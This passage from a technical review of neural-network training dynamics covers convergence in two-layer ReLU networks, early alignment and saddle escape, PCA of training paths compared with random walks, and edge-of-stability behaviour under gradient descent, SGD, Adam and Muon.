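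Chizat and Bach's experiments suggest that moderate widths can be enough. They used mini-batch SGD to train ReLU networks on Gaussian inputs labelled by a network with four neurons. A run with five neurons failed, but runs with 10 and 100 succeeded. On several artificial problems, they needed only slightly more neurons than the simplest solution. Training only the output weights, with the input weights fixed on a grid, required a number of neurons that grew exponentially with the dimension.

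The theory is still far from matching these numbers. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that existing mean-field guarantees need exponential width for teachers with more than one neuron. Huang and colleagues, whose runs often got stuck when student and teacher had equal width, also describe the mean-field results as largely non-quantitative.

### Minima that a spread-out start avoids

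For the three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues, a spurious minimum exists at every student width from three upwards, which seems to conflict with the mean-field theorem. At that minimum, the student's neurons point in only three directions, whatever the width, and none points at 240°, the direction of the third teacher neuron. By the kernel formula, a small extra neuron at 240° would lower the loss by about 0.015 per unit of its weight. The point is still a local minimum because no small change to the existing neurons can turn one of them to 240°.

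A network whose neurons start in all directions has some near 240°. If training approached the spurious minimum, those neurons would grow and move the network away from it. So a minimum can exist at every width and still be unreachable from a spread-out start in the infinite-width limit. Starting all the neurons in the three bad directions would violate the theorem's assumption and leave the network stuck. For a finite network with a random start, neither result gives the probability of ending at the minimum, since a narrow network may have no neuron near 240°.

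### Large and small starting weights

The size of the starting weights determines whether the network learns features during training. Suppose the network sums the contributions of m neurons, each with starting weights of order 1. The contributions have random signs, so the output is of order √m. Moving every neuron by about 1/√m in a coordinated way can change the output by the same amount, so in a very wide network each neuron hardly moves. As Huang and Deng explain, the network then behaves like a model with fixed features, a regime known as lazy training.

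In lazy training, gradient descent on wide networks provably reaches a global minimum of the training loss at an exponential rate. This resembles the last step in the proof of the absence theorem, where only the output weights need adjusting. However, the features do not adapt in lazy training, which can lead to poor results on new data.

If the starting weights are smaller by a factor of √m, each neuron has to change by an amount comparable to its own size, and the network learns features. In *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) analyse gradient flow from such weights, scaled by a further small factor λ. Their results concern the training loss of ReLU networks with one output.

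At first the network's output is almost zero, so the neurons do not affect each other. With squared error, each neuron follows

dw/dt = u·D(w) and du/dt = w·D(w), where D(w) = (1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ,

and the sum runs over the examples to which the neuron responds. The direction of w changes at a rate that does not depend on λ. The size of the weights grows exponentially from a value proportional to λ, so it takes a time proportional to ln(1/λ) to become noticeable. A smaller start therefore gives the directions longer to settle.

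Boursier and Flammarion proved that, under mild conditions on the data and on the starting neurons, almost every neuron ends this phase either pointing in one of a few directions determined by the data or responding to no example. They call this early alignment, which Maennel and colleagues first described in 2018. The largest λ for which the theorem holds depends on the data but not on the width, so the theorem also covers infinitely wide networks.

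### Three points that defeat every width

Early alignment can destroy the coverage that the mean-field theorem needs. Take the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with targets 1, 0.1 and 1, and give the neurons biases. Two neurons fit these points, for example ρ(0.05 + 1.056x) + ρ(0.05 − 1.056x). Yet gradient flow from a small start gets stuck:

1. The weighted sum of the examples, with the bias as an extra input, is (0, 0.7). Every neuron with a positive output weight that responds to at least one point turns to this direction, where it gives the same output at all three points.
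2. These neurons grow together like a single neuron until the network outputs 0.7 everywhere. This is the best straight-line fit, with a summed squared error of 0.54.
3. The network is now 0.6 too high in the middle and 0.3 too low at each end. A neuron with a positive output weight that responds only to one end would help, but none is left.
4. A neuron with a negative output weight does not help. A ReLU neuron's response is convex in x, so its response in the middle is at most the average of its responses at the ends. Any correction in the middle therefore costs at least as much at the ends.

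Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens at every width, for all small enough initial weights and for a range of data sets near this one. Their theorem requires each output weight to start at least as large as the neuron's input weights, so the conservation law fixes its sign. When the output weights start smaller, some change sign during alignment, the neurons keep covering all directions in this example, and training reaches zero loss. In a larger experiment with such a start, however, the network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, although fitting the data required eight.

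The result does not contradict Chizat and Bach's global convergence theorem, because it uses a non-differentiable activation and finite data. With a smooth activation, neurons near a stationary neuron move slowly, so no gap opens between them. With ReLU, a neuron that responds to no example stays still, while its neighbour across the kink moves away at full speed. The gap between them contains the directions that the network later needs. Boursier and Flammarion note that Wojtowytsch proved a version of the theorem for ReLU with an infinite data set, where these jumps in speed disappear.

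They think such stuck solutions may still work well on new data, because alignment leaves the network with a simple function. In the three-point example, training finds the best fit possible with a single neuron.

### From saddle to saddle

After alignment the loss often falls in steps. Wu and colleagues explain this with escape neurons, which have zero output weight and can turn in a direction that reduces the error. By the conservation law, a neuron that starts with tiny weights keeps its input and output weights nearly equal in size, so near a saddle the neurons that can lower the loss are those whose weights are still tiny. These neurons grow slowly at first, which produces a plateau. They then grow quickly, adding a kink to the learned function and lowering the loss. When no remaining small neuron can lower the loss, training stops at a local minimum.

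Wu and colleagues' run with 50 neurons and five data points stopped this way. It used gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 and starting weights with a standard deviation of 5 × 10⁻⁶. They then repeated the run with the same starting directions and weights 175 times larger. The neurons grew sooner, before some of their groups could merge, so four groups survived instead of two, and the network reached zero loss. The plateaus were also less flat because the trajectory stayed farther from the saddles. The network learned features in both runs. Their theorem identifies which neurons must change for the loss to fall, but it does not describe the whole trajectory from one saddle to the next.

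Li and colleagues studied gradient flow on the population loss for two student and two teacher neurons, with Gaussian inputs, output weights fixed at 1, and an angle of at most 90° between the teacher's weight vectors. They proved that every critical point with two non-zero student vectors is either a global minimum or a saddle.

From a small initialisation, both students first turn towards the direction halfway between the teacher vectors, because the linear part of the teacher's output depends only on the sum of those vectors. With 1,000 inputs, a random student vector has an overlap of only about 0.03 with any given direction. The signal towards the sum is proportional to this overlap, while the signal that separates the two teachers is proportional to its square, about 0.001.

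For perpendicular teacher vectors, the students approach a saddle where both point halfway between the teachers and their lengths add up to about 1.51. By the kernel formula, the loss falls from 0.66 at the start to 0.089 at this saddle. The students then separate, and each turns towards a different teacher. Li and colleagues proved that typical small starts lead to a global minimum. For a more structured start, they also proved that the time to escape the saddle grows at most logarithmically with the number of inputs.

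### A target that small weights help to learn

Small starting weights can also keep training away from bad saddles. At the flat saddles from *When Both Layers Learn* described earlier, two ReLU neurons trained to fit a linear function a·x have input weights pointing in the same direction. In two runs with output weights fixed at 1 and −1, gradient descent reached the global minimum when the input weights started near the origin, but stopped at a saddle with input weights a and 2a when they started near 1.5a.

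Early alignment explains the difference. For Gaussian inputs, the average of (a·x)x over the half of the inputs that activate a neuron is a, whichever half it is. Small neurons therefore turn towards a if their output weight is positive and towards −a if it is negative. If there is one of each, together they end up computing ρ(a·x) − ρ(−a·x), which equals a·x.

The convergence theorem covers ordinary gradient descent with finite steps on a finite data set, with both layers trained and features learned. The number of examples must be at least a constant times the number of inputs. The neurons first align, then grow, and finally approach the solution, with the squared error in the weights shrinking by a constant factor at each step. The probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of inputs if the two output weights start with opposite signs.

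That condition is necessary in practice. In experiments with 100 inputs and a step size of 0.1, runs with two neurons got stuck only when both output weights started with the same sign, which happens half the time. With random signs, the chance that all output weights start with the same sign is one in eight for four neurons and about one in 500 for ten. Runs with more than two neurons typically reached a global minimum. In those runs, the neurons with positive output weights summed to a and those with negative output weights summed to −a, though no single neuron aligned with either vector.

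## The paths that training runs take

Most convergence theory for one-hidden-layer networks assumes gradient flow or very small steps. Practical networks are deeper and train with large steps, so researchers save the weights during real training runs and study the paths they take directly.

### Drawing a path on a plane

A recorded run is a list of points in parameter space, which must be projected onto two axes to be drawn. Random directions work for plots around a single solution but are useless for paths. With a million parameters, a random direction has an expected absolute cosine of only about 0.0008 with any fixed direction, so a random axis captures less than a thousandth of the movement. Some plots use the direction from the initial to the final weights as one axis and a random direction as the other. Li and colleagues point out that this makes the path look straight whatever its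 real shape, because the random axis captures almost none of the movement.

They use principal component analysis (PCA) instead, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. They save the weights after every epoch, subtract the final weights from each set, and keep the two directions that account for the most variation. They then compute the loss over the plane that these directions span and draw the path on top of the contours.

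For VGG-9 on CIFAR-10, the paths at first crossed the contours at right angles, as steepest descent would. Later in training, the paths of runs with small batches and weight decay went almost parallel to the contours and circled the solution. When the step size was cut, they turned inwards, leaving a visible kink. The two plotted axes captured between 40% and 90% of the variation in the paths. Li and colleagues conclude that training paths are very low-dimensional, which fits their view that good solutions are surrounded by wide, nearly convex regions.

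The points in such a plot are projections of the run's real points onto the plane, so the contours do not give the loss that the run had at each point. If the plane captures 40% of the variation, the other 60% lies off it.

### Random walks look low-dimensional too

*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that a high share of variance in two PCA axes is not evidence that a path is simple, because random walks have this property too. The walks it studied add an independent random vector at every step, in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that, in a long walk, component k of the PCA holds a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance. The first two components hold 61% and 15%, or 76% together, although the walk has no preferred direction.

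The plotted walk also looks smooth. Its position along component k follows a cosine with k half-periods, so on the first two axes the path is (cos s, cos 2s), up to scale. Since cos 2s = 2cos²s − 1, this is a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely. In the limit of a long walk, momentum does not change each component's share of the variance.

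A random walk in a bowl is closer to SGD, because each step is also pulled towards the minimum. If the pull shrinks the distance to the minimum by 1% per step and the random part of each step has length 1, a walk that starts at the minimum moves outwards for about 50 steps. It then moves around on a sphere of radius about 7 and, in a high-dimensional space, practically never returns to the minimum. In a bowl with unequal curvatures, the directions of least curvature eventually dominate the PCA. The PCA plane of a long run therefore tends to show the loss where it varies least, whereas plots along the top Hessian eigenvectors show it where it varies most.

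Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these walks with the path of a ResNet-50 that they trained on ImageNet for 150,000 steps. They first projected the network's parameters, about 25 million, onto 30,000 random dimensions. The variances of the path's principal components matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger, particularly near the end of training. They interpret this as a random walk with a steady drift. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 moved more directly than a random walk at the start of training, and by the middle it resembled the walk in a bowl.

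A fair comparison therefore needs a simulated walk with the same number of saved points, momentum and pattern of step lengths as the real run. The step lengths matter because steps that shrink during training also change the plotted path. The comparison should cover many principal components, since the first two are large for both the real run and the simulated walk. By this standard, the main feature of the ResNet-50 path is steady movement in one direction, and the smooth curve in the plot needs no special explanation.

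### Does learning happen in a tiny subspace?

Another claim is that the gradient, which can be measured at each step without PCA, lies mostly in a few dimensions. In a classification task with k classes, the Hessian usually has about k large eigenvalues and many small ones. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that soon after training starts, nearly all of the gradient lies in the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors. In one of their networks, which had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and classified MNIST digits, 10 directions out of about 90,000 held nearly the whole gradient.

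The top space also changed little after about the first 100 steps, although the eigenvectors could rotate within it. The space of the next ten eigenvectors was not stable in this way. A small step along the negative gradient lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient and η is the step size (written h in earlier sections). If nearly all of g lies in the top space, a step along only that part of g should lower the loss almost as much, so Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that learning may happen mostly in the top space.

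Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* with a fully connected network trained on 5,000 MNIST images, a convolutional network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a transformer trained on 1,000 sentences. Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the top space, they restricted SGD's updates to either that space or the directions orthogonal to it, recomputing the top eigenvectors at every step. When the updates stayed inside the top space, the loss stopped falling and slowly rose. When they stayed outside it, the loss fell as fast as with ordinary SGD, even though the restriction removed most of each update. The convolutional network had reached only 53% training accuracy when the restriction began, so the result is not limited to the end of training.

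The noise in SGD causes the misleading alignment. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradient descent with the exact gradient, the fraction of the gradient in the top space quickly fell to about zero, and it rose again when they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path.

Their two-parameter example shows how this can happen. The loss is ½(1000x² + y²), and each SGD step uses this loss with either 100xy or −100xy added at random. At y = 0.5 with a step size of 0.0001, a step shrinks x by a tenth and then shifts it by 0.005 in either direction, so the size of x stays around 0.01. The gradient of the full loss at (0.01, 0.5) is (10, 0.5), which points almost exactly along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, and after one more step its average contribution is 0.053, because the random shift outweighs the shrinking. y contributes more, 0.125, and shrinks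 slowly but steadily.

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for quadratic losses with many dimensions. Steps restricted to a group of directions lower the expected loss only if the step size is below a limit, which is usually far lower for steep directions. In the example, the limit is about 0.00008 along x, the steep direction, and 0.4 along y. A step size between the two limits, such as 0.0001, raises the loss along x and lowers it along y.

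They also explain why the alignment persists. When alignment is low, it rises if the step size exceeds a critical value that depends on the current weights, and falls otherwise. When alignment is almost perfect, it falls on average whatever the step size. If training starts far from the minimum and uses a constant step size, alignment therefore drops at first and later settles at a high level. The proofs assume a fixed quadratic loss and Gaussian noise, so they explain a mechanism but do not show that it is the only one at work in neural networks.

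The tiny-subspace idea fails for the top Hessian directions, but training can still succeed in a fairly small space chosen differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) uses the derivative of the final weights with respect to the initial ones to choose fixed directions. Training reached about the same test loss as usual when restricted to several hundred directions in which it amplifies or shrinks changes to the initial weights. SGD made no progress when restricted to directions in which training leaves such changes almost unaltered.

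### The edge of stability

Song and colleagues found that the exact gradient also concentrates in the top space when the step size is large, but for a different reason. The limit that keeps runs near the entrance of a channel applies here too. On a quadratic with curvature λ, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the weight diverges once λ exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.1, this limit is 20. At λ = 15 the factor is −0.5, so each step crosses the minimum but halves the distance to it. At λ = 21 the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is more than 100 times as far away as it was at the start.

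Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of many networks while training them with the exact gradient. The sharpness tended to rise as long as it was below 2/η, where η is the step size, which they call progressive sharpening. In a tanh network with two hidden layers and a step size of 0.01, it rose to 200. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

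On a quadratic loss, the weights would then diverge. The network's loss instead kept falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 during training, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped only at the new limit of 300, so the step size had been holding it down.

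Avoiding the edge of stability can take far more training steps. With nearly infinitesimal steps, the sharpness of a VGG on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the stability limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, training finished in 329 steps.

The pattern has exceptions. With the cross-entropy loss, common in classification, sharpness usually drops at the end of training. Sharpness also rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so the edge of stability may matter less for many of the networks that the landscape theorems describe. A one-hidden-layer tanh network did reach it on a small regression task, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that two-layer networks often finish with a sharpness well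 below 2/η.

### Why the swings do not grow forever

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) starts from a feedback effect that a quadratic approximation misses. Suppose the loss contains the term ½yx², so that y is the curvature along x. The term's derivative with respect to y is ½x², which is positive on both sides of the valley floor. When the weights are off the floor, a gradient step therefore lowers y, and larger swings lower it faster. Once y falls back below 2/η, the swings shrink.

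In general, an oscillation of size x along the direction of highest curvature adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, where S is the sharpness. When gradient descent oscillates this way, it therefore also performs gradient descent on the sharpness.

When several directions swing at once, the exact motion is often chaotic, so Cohen, Damian and colleagues average over the swings. The averaged path, which they call the central flow, satisfies

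dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S],

where w is the weights and σ² is the average squared size of the swings. If the loss gradient is pushing the sharpness up, only one value of σ² keeps it at exactly 2/η:

σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

Substituting this value into the equation removes the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness. The weights still move downhill in every direction that leaves the sharpness unchanged. The loss falls steadily along this path. The measured loss is bumpy because the weights swing around the path, which adds about ½Sσ² on average.

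They tested the equation on several architectures. For a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10, gradient descent stayed close to the central flow but moved far from gradient flow after reaching the edge of stability. Theorems about where gradient flow ends therefore may not describe training with a large step size. In many networks, gradient descent tracks gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η.

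The derivation is informal, covers only training with the exact gradient, and assumes progressive sharpening. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) likewise notes that earlier accounts assumed that sharpness rises and did not define the mechanism.

### Small batches, Adam and language models

SGD usually keeps the sharpness below 2/η, and smaller batches keep it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, explain this by the fact that each step responds to the loss on its own batch. They define batch sharpness as the curvature of a batch's loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches with more weight on those with large gradients. In fully connected networks trained on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there for every batch size, while the ordinary sharpness levelled off at a lower value. Occasionally, several unusually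 sharp batches in a row pushed the weights out of the region they were in, after which batch sharpness dropped and climbed again.

The gap can be small. In one run in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), with 2/η at 200 and batches of 100, the ordinary sharpness settled at about 200, compared with 208 for the exact gradient. Batch sharpness was about 183, lower than the ordinary sharpness.

Adam takes a larger step for weights whose recent gradients were small. Its stability depends on the Hessian rescaled in the same way, so the original Hessian can be much sharper than under gradient descent. The table gives the level at which each method becomes unstable on a quadratic loss, where β is the momentum setting and γ is the strength of weight decay.

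| Method | Quantity with a limit | Limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Sharpness | 2/η | 200 for η = 0.01 |
| Gradient descent with standard (Polyak) momentum | Sharpness | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 for η = 0.01, β = 0.9 |
| SGD | Batch sharpness | 2/η | 200 for η = 0.01 |
| Adam with weight decay | Sharpness of the rescaled Hessian | (2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β) | about 38,000 for η = 0.001, β = 0.9, γ = 0.1 |

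The formula for Adam with weight decay comes from Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. Computing the sharpness of a large language model takes too long, so they use 2/η_c as a substitute, where η_c is the smallest step size along the optimiser's update that would raise the loss. Finding η_c takes five or six passes through the network. The substitute measures curvature only along the update, so it can be well below the true sharpness when the update does not point in the direction of greatest curvature.

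In small transformers, the substitute followed the sharpness of the rescaled Hessian. Both fell while the learning rate warmed up, levelled off while it was constant and rose when it decayed. The substitute also showed progressive sharpening in saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. In the language models of Zhou and colleagues, however, sharpness fell at first. Large learning rates with too little warm-up led to loss spikes and early plateaus in those models.

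Kalra and colleagues also applied the measure to fine-tuning, to measure how large a step could be before it raised the original pretraining loss. Scores on school mathematics improved when the steps exceeded this limit, while scores on general knowledge were better when the steps stayed below it.

The evidence is less settled for Muon, a newer optimiser that changes each weight matrix's gradient so that the step is almost equally large in all of its singular directions. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that the edge seen with Adam disappears with Muon, and suggests that Muon's updates align poorly with the eigenvectors of the rescaled Hessian. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version without momentum on language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that sharpness, measured in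 a way suited to Muon's steps, did level off near 2/η.

Other signs of the edge did not all appear together, however. On a one-dimensional quadratic, a gradient step at ηλ = 2 leaves the loss unchanged and lands exactly opposite the starting point, so the next step undoes it. In the Muon runs, the average change in loss per step came close to zero while successive updates were still far from opposite. Larger batches made the updates more nearly opposite. Whether a run is "at the edge" can therefore depend on which quantity one measures. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Cai and co-workers, who found that signs of the edge were common but not universal in language-model training with SGD and Adam.

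### What a plot of the final weights leaves out

A plot centred on the final weights shows the loss around one point, which depends partly on the training settings. For the VGG network, a step size of 0.16 should hold the sharpness near 12.5, while gradient flow on the same loss passes through points about 180 times sharper. Plots around points on the two paths could look like plots of different losses.

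This also affects comparisons of flatness. If SGD with small batches ends in a flatter region, its stability limit may be the reason, whether or not flat solutions generalise better. Multiplying the sharpness by the step size makes runs with the exact gradient easier to compare. A product near 2 suggests that the step size set the sharpness, while a much smaller one suggests another cause.

The choice of axes also affects what a plot shows. Planes along the top Hessian eigenvectors show the steep walls between which the weights swing, but Song and colleagues found that lasting progress came from movement in other directions. PCA planes of long runs tend to follow gentle directions and can miss the walls. Both kinds of plot show the loss around one point, while the feedback that keeps training stable depends on how the curvature changes from place to place.

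A loss landscape plot also depends on when in training it is made. Many language models finish training with a decaying learning rate, and Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness rose during that phase in their runs, so the final weights were in a sharper region than the one where most of the training happened.
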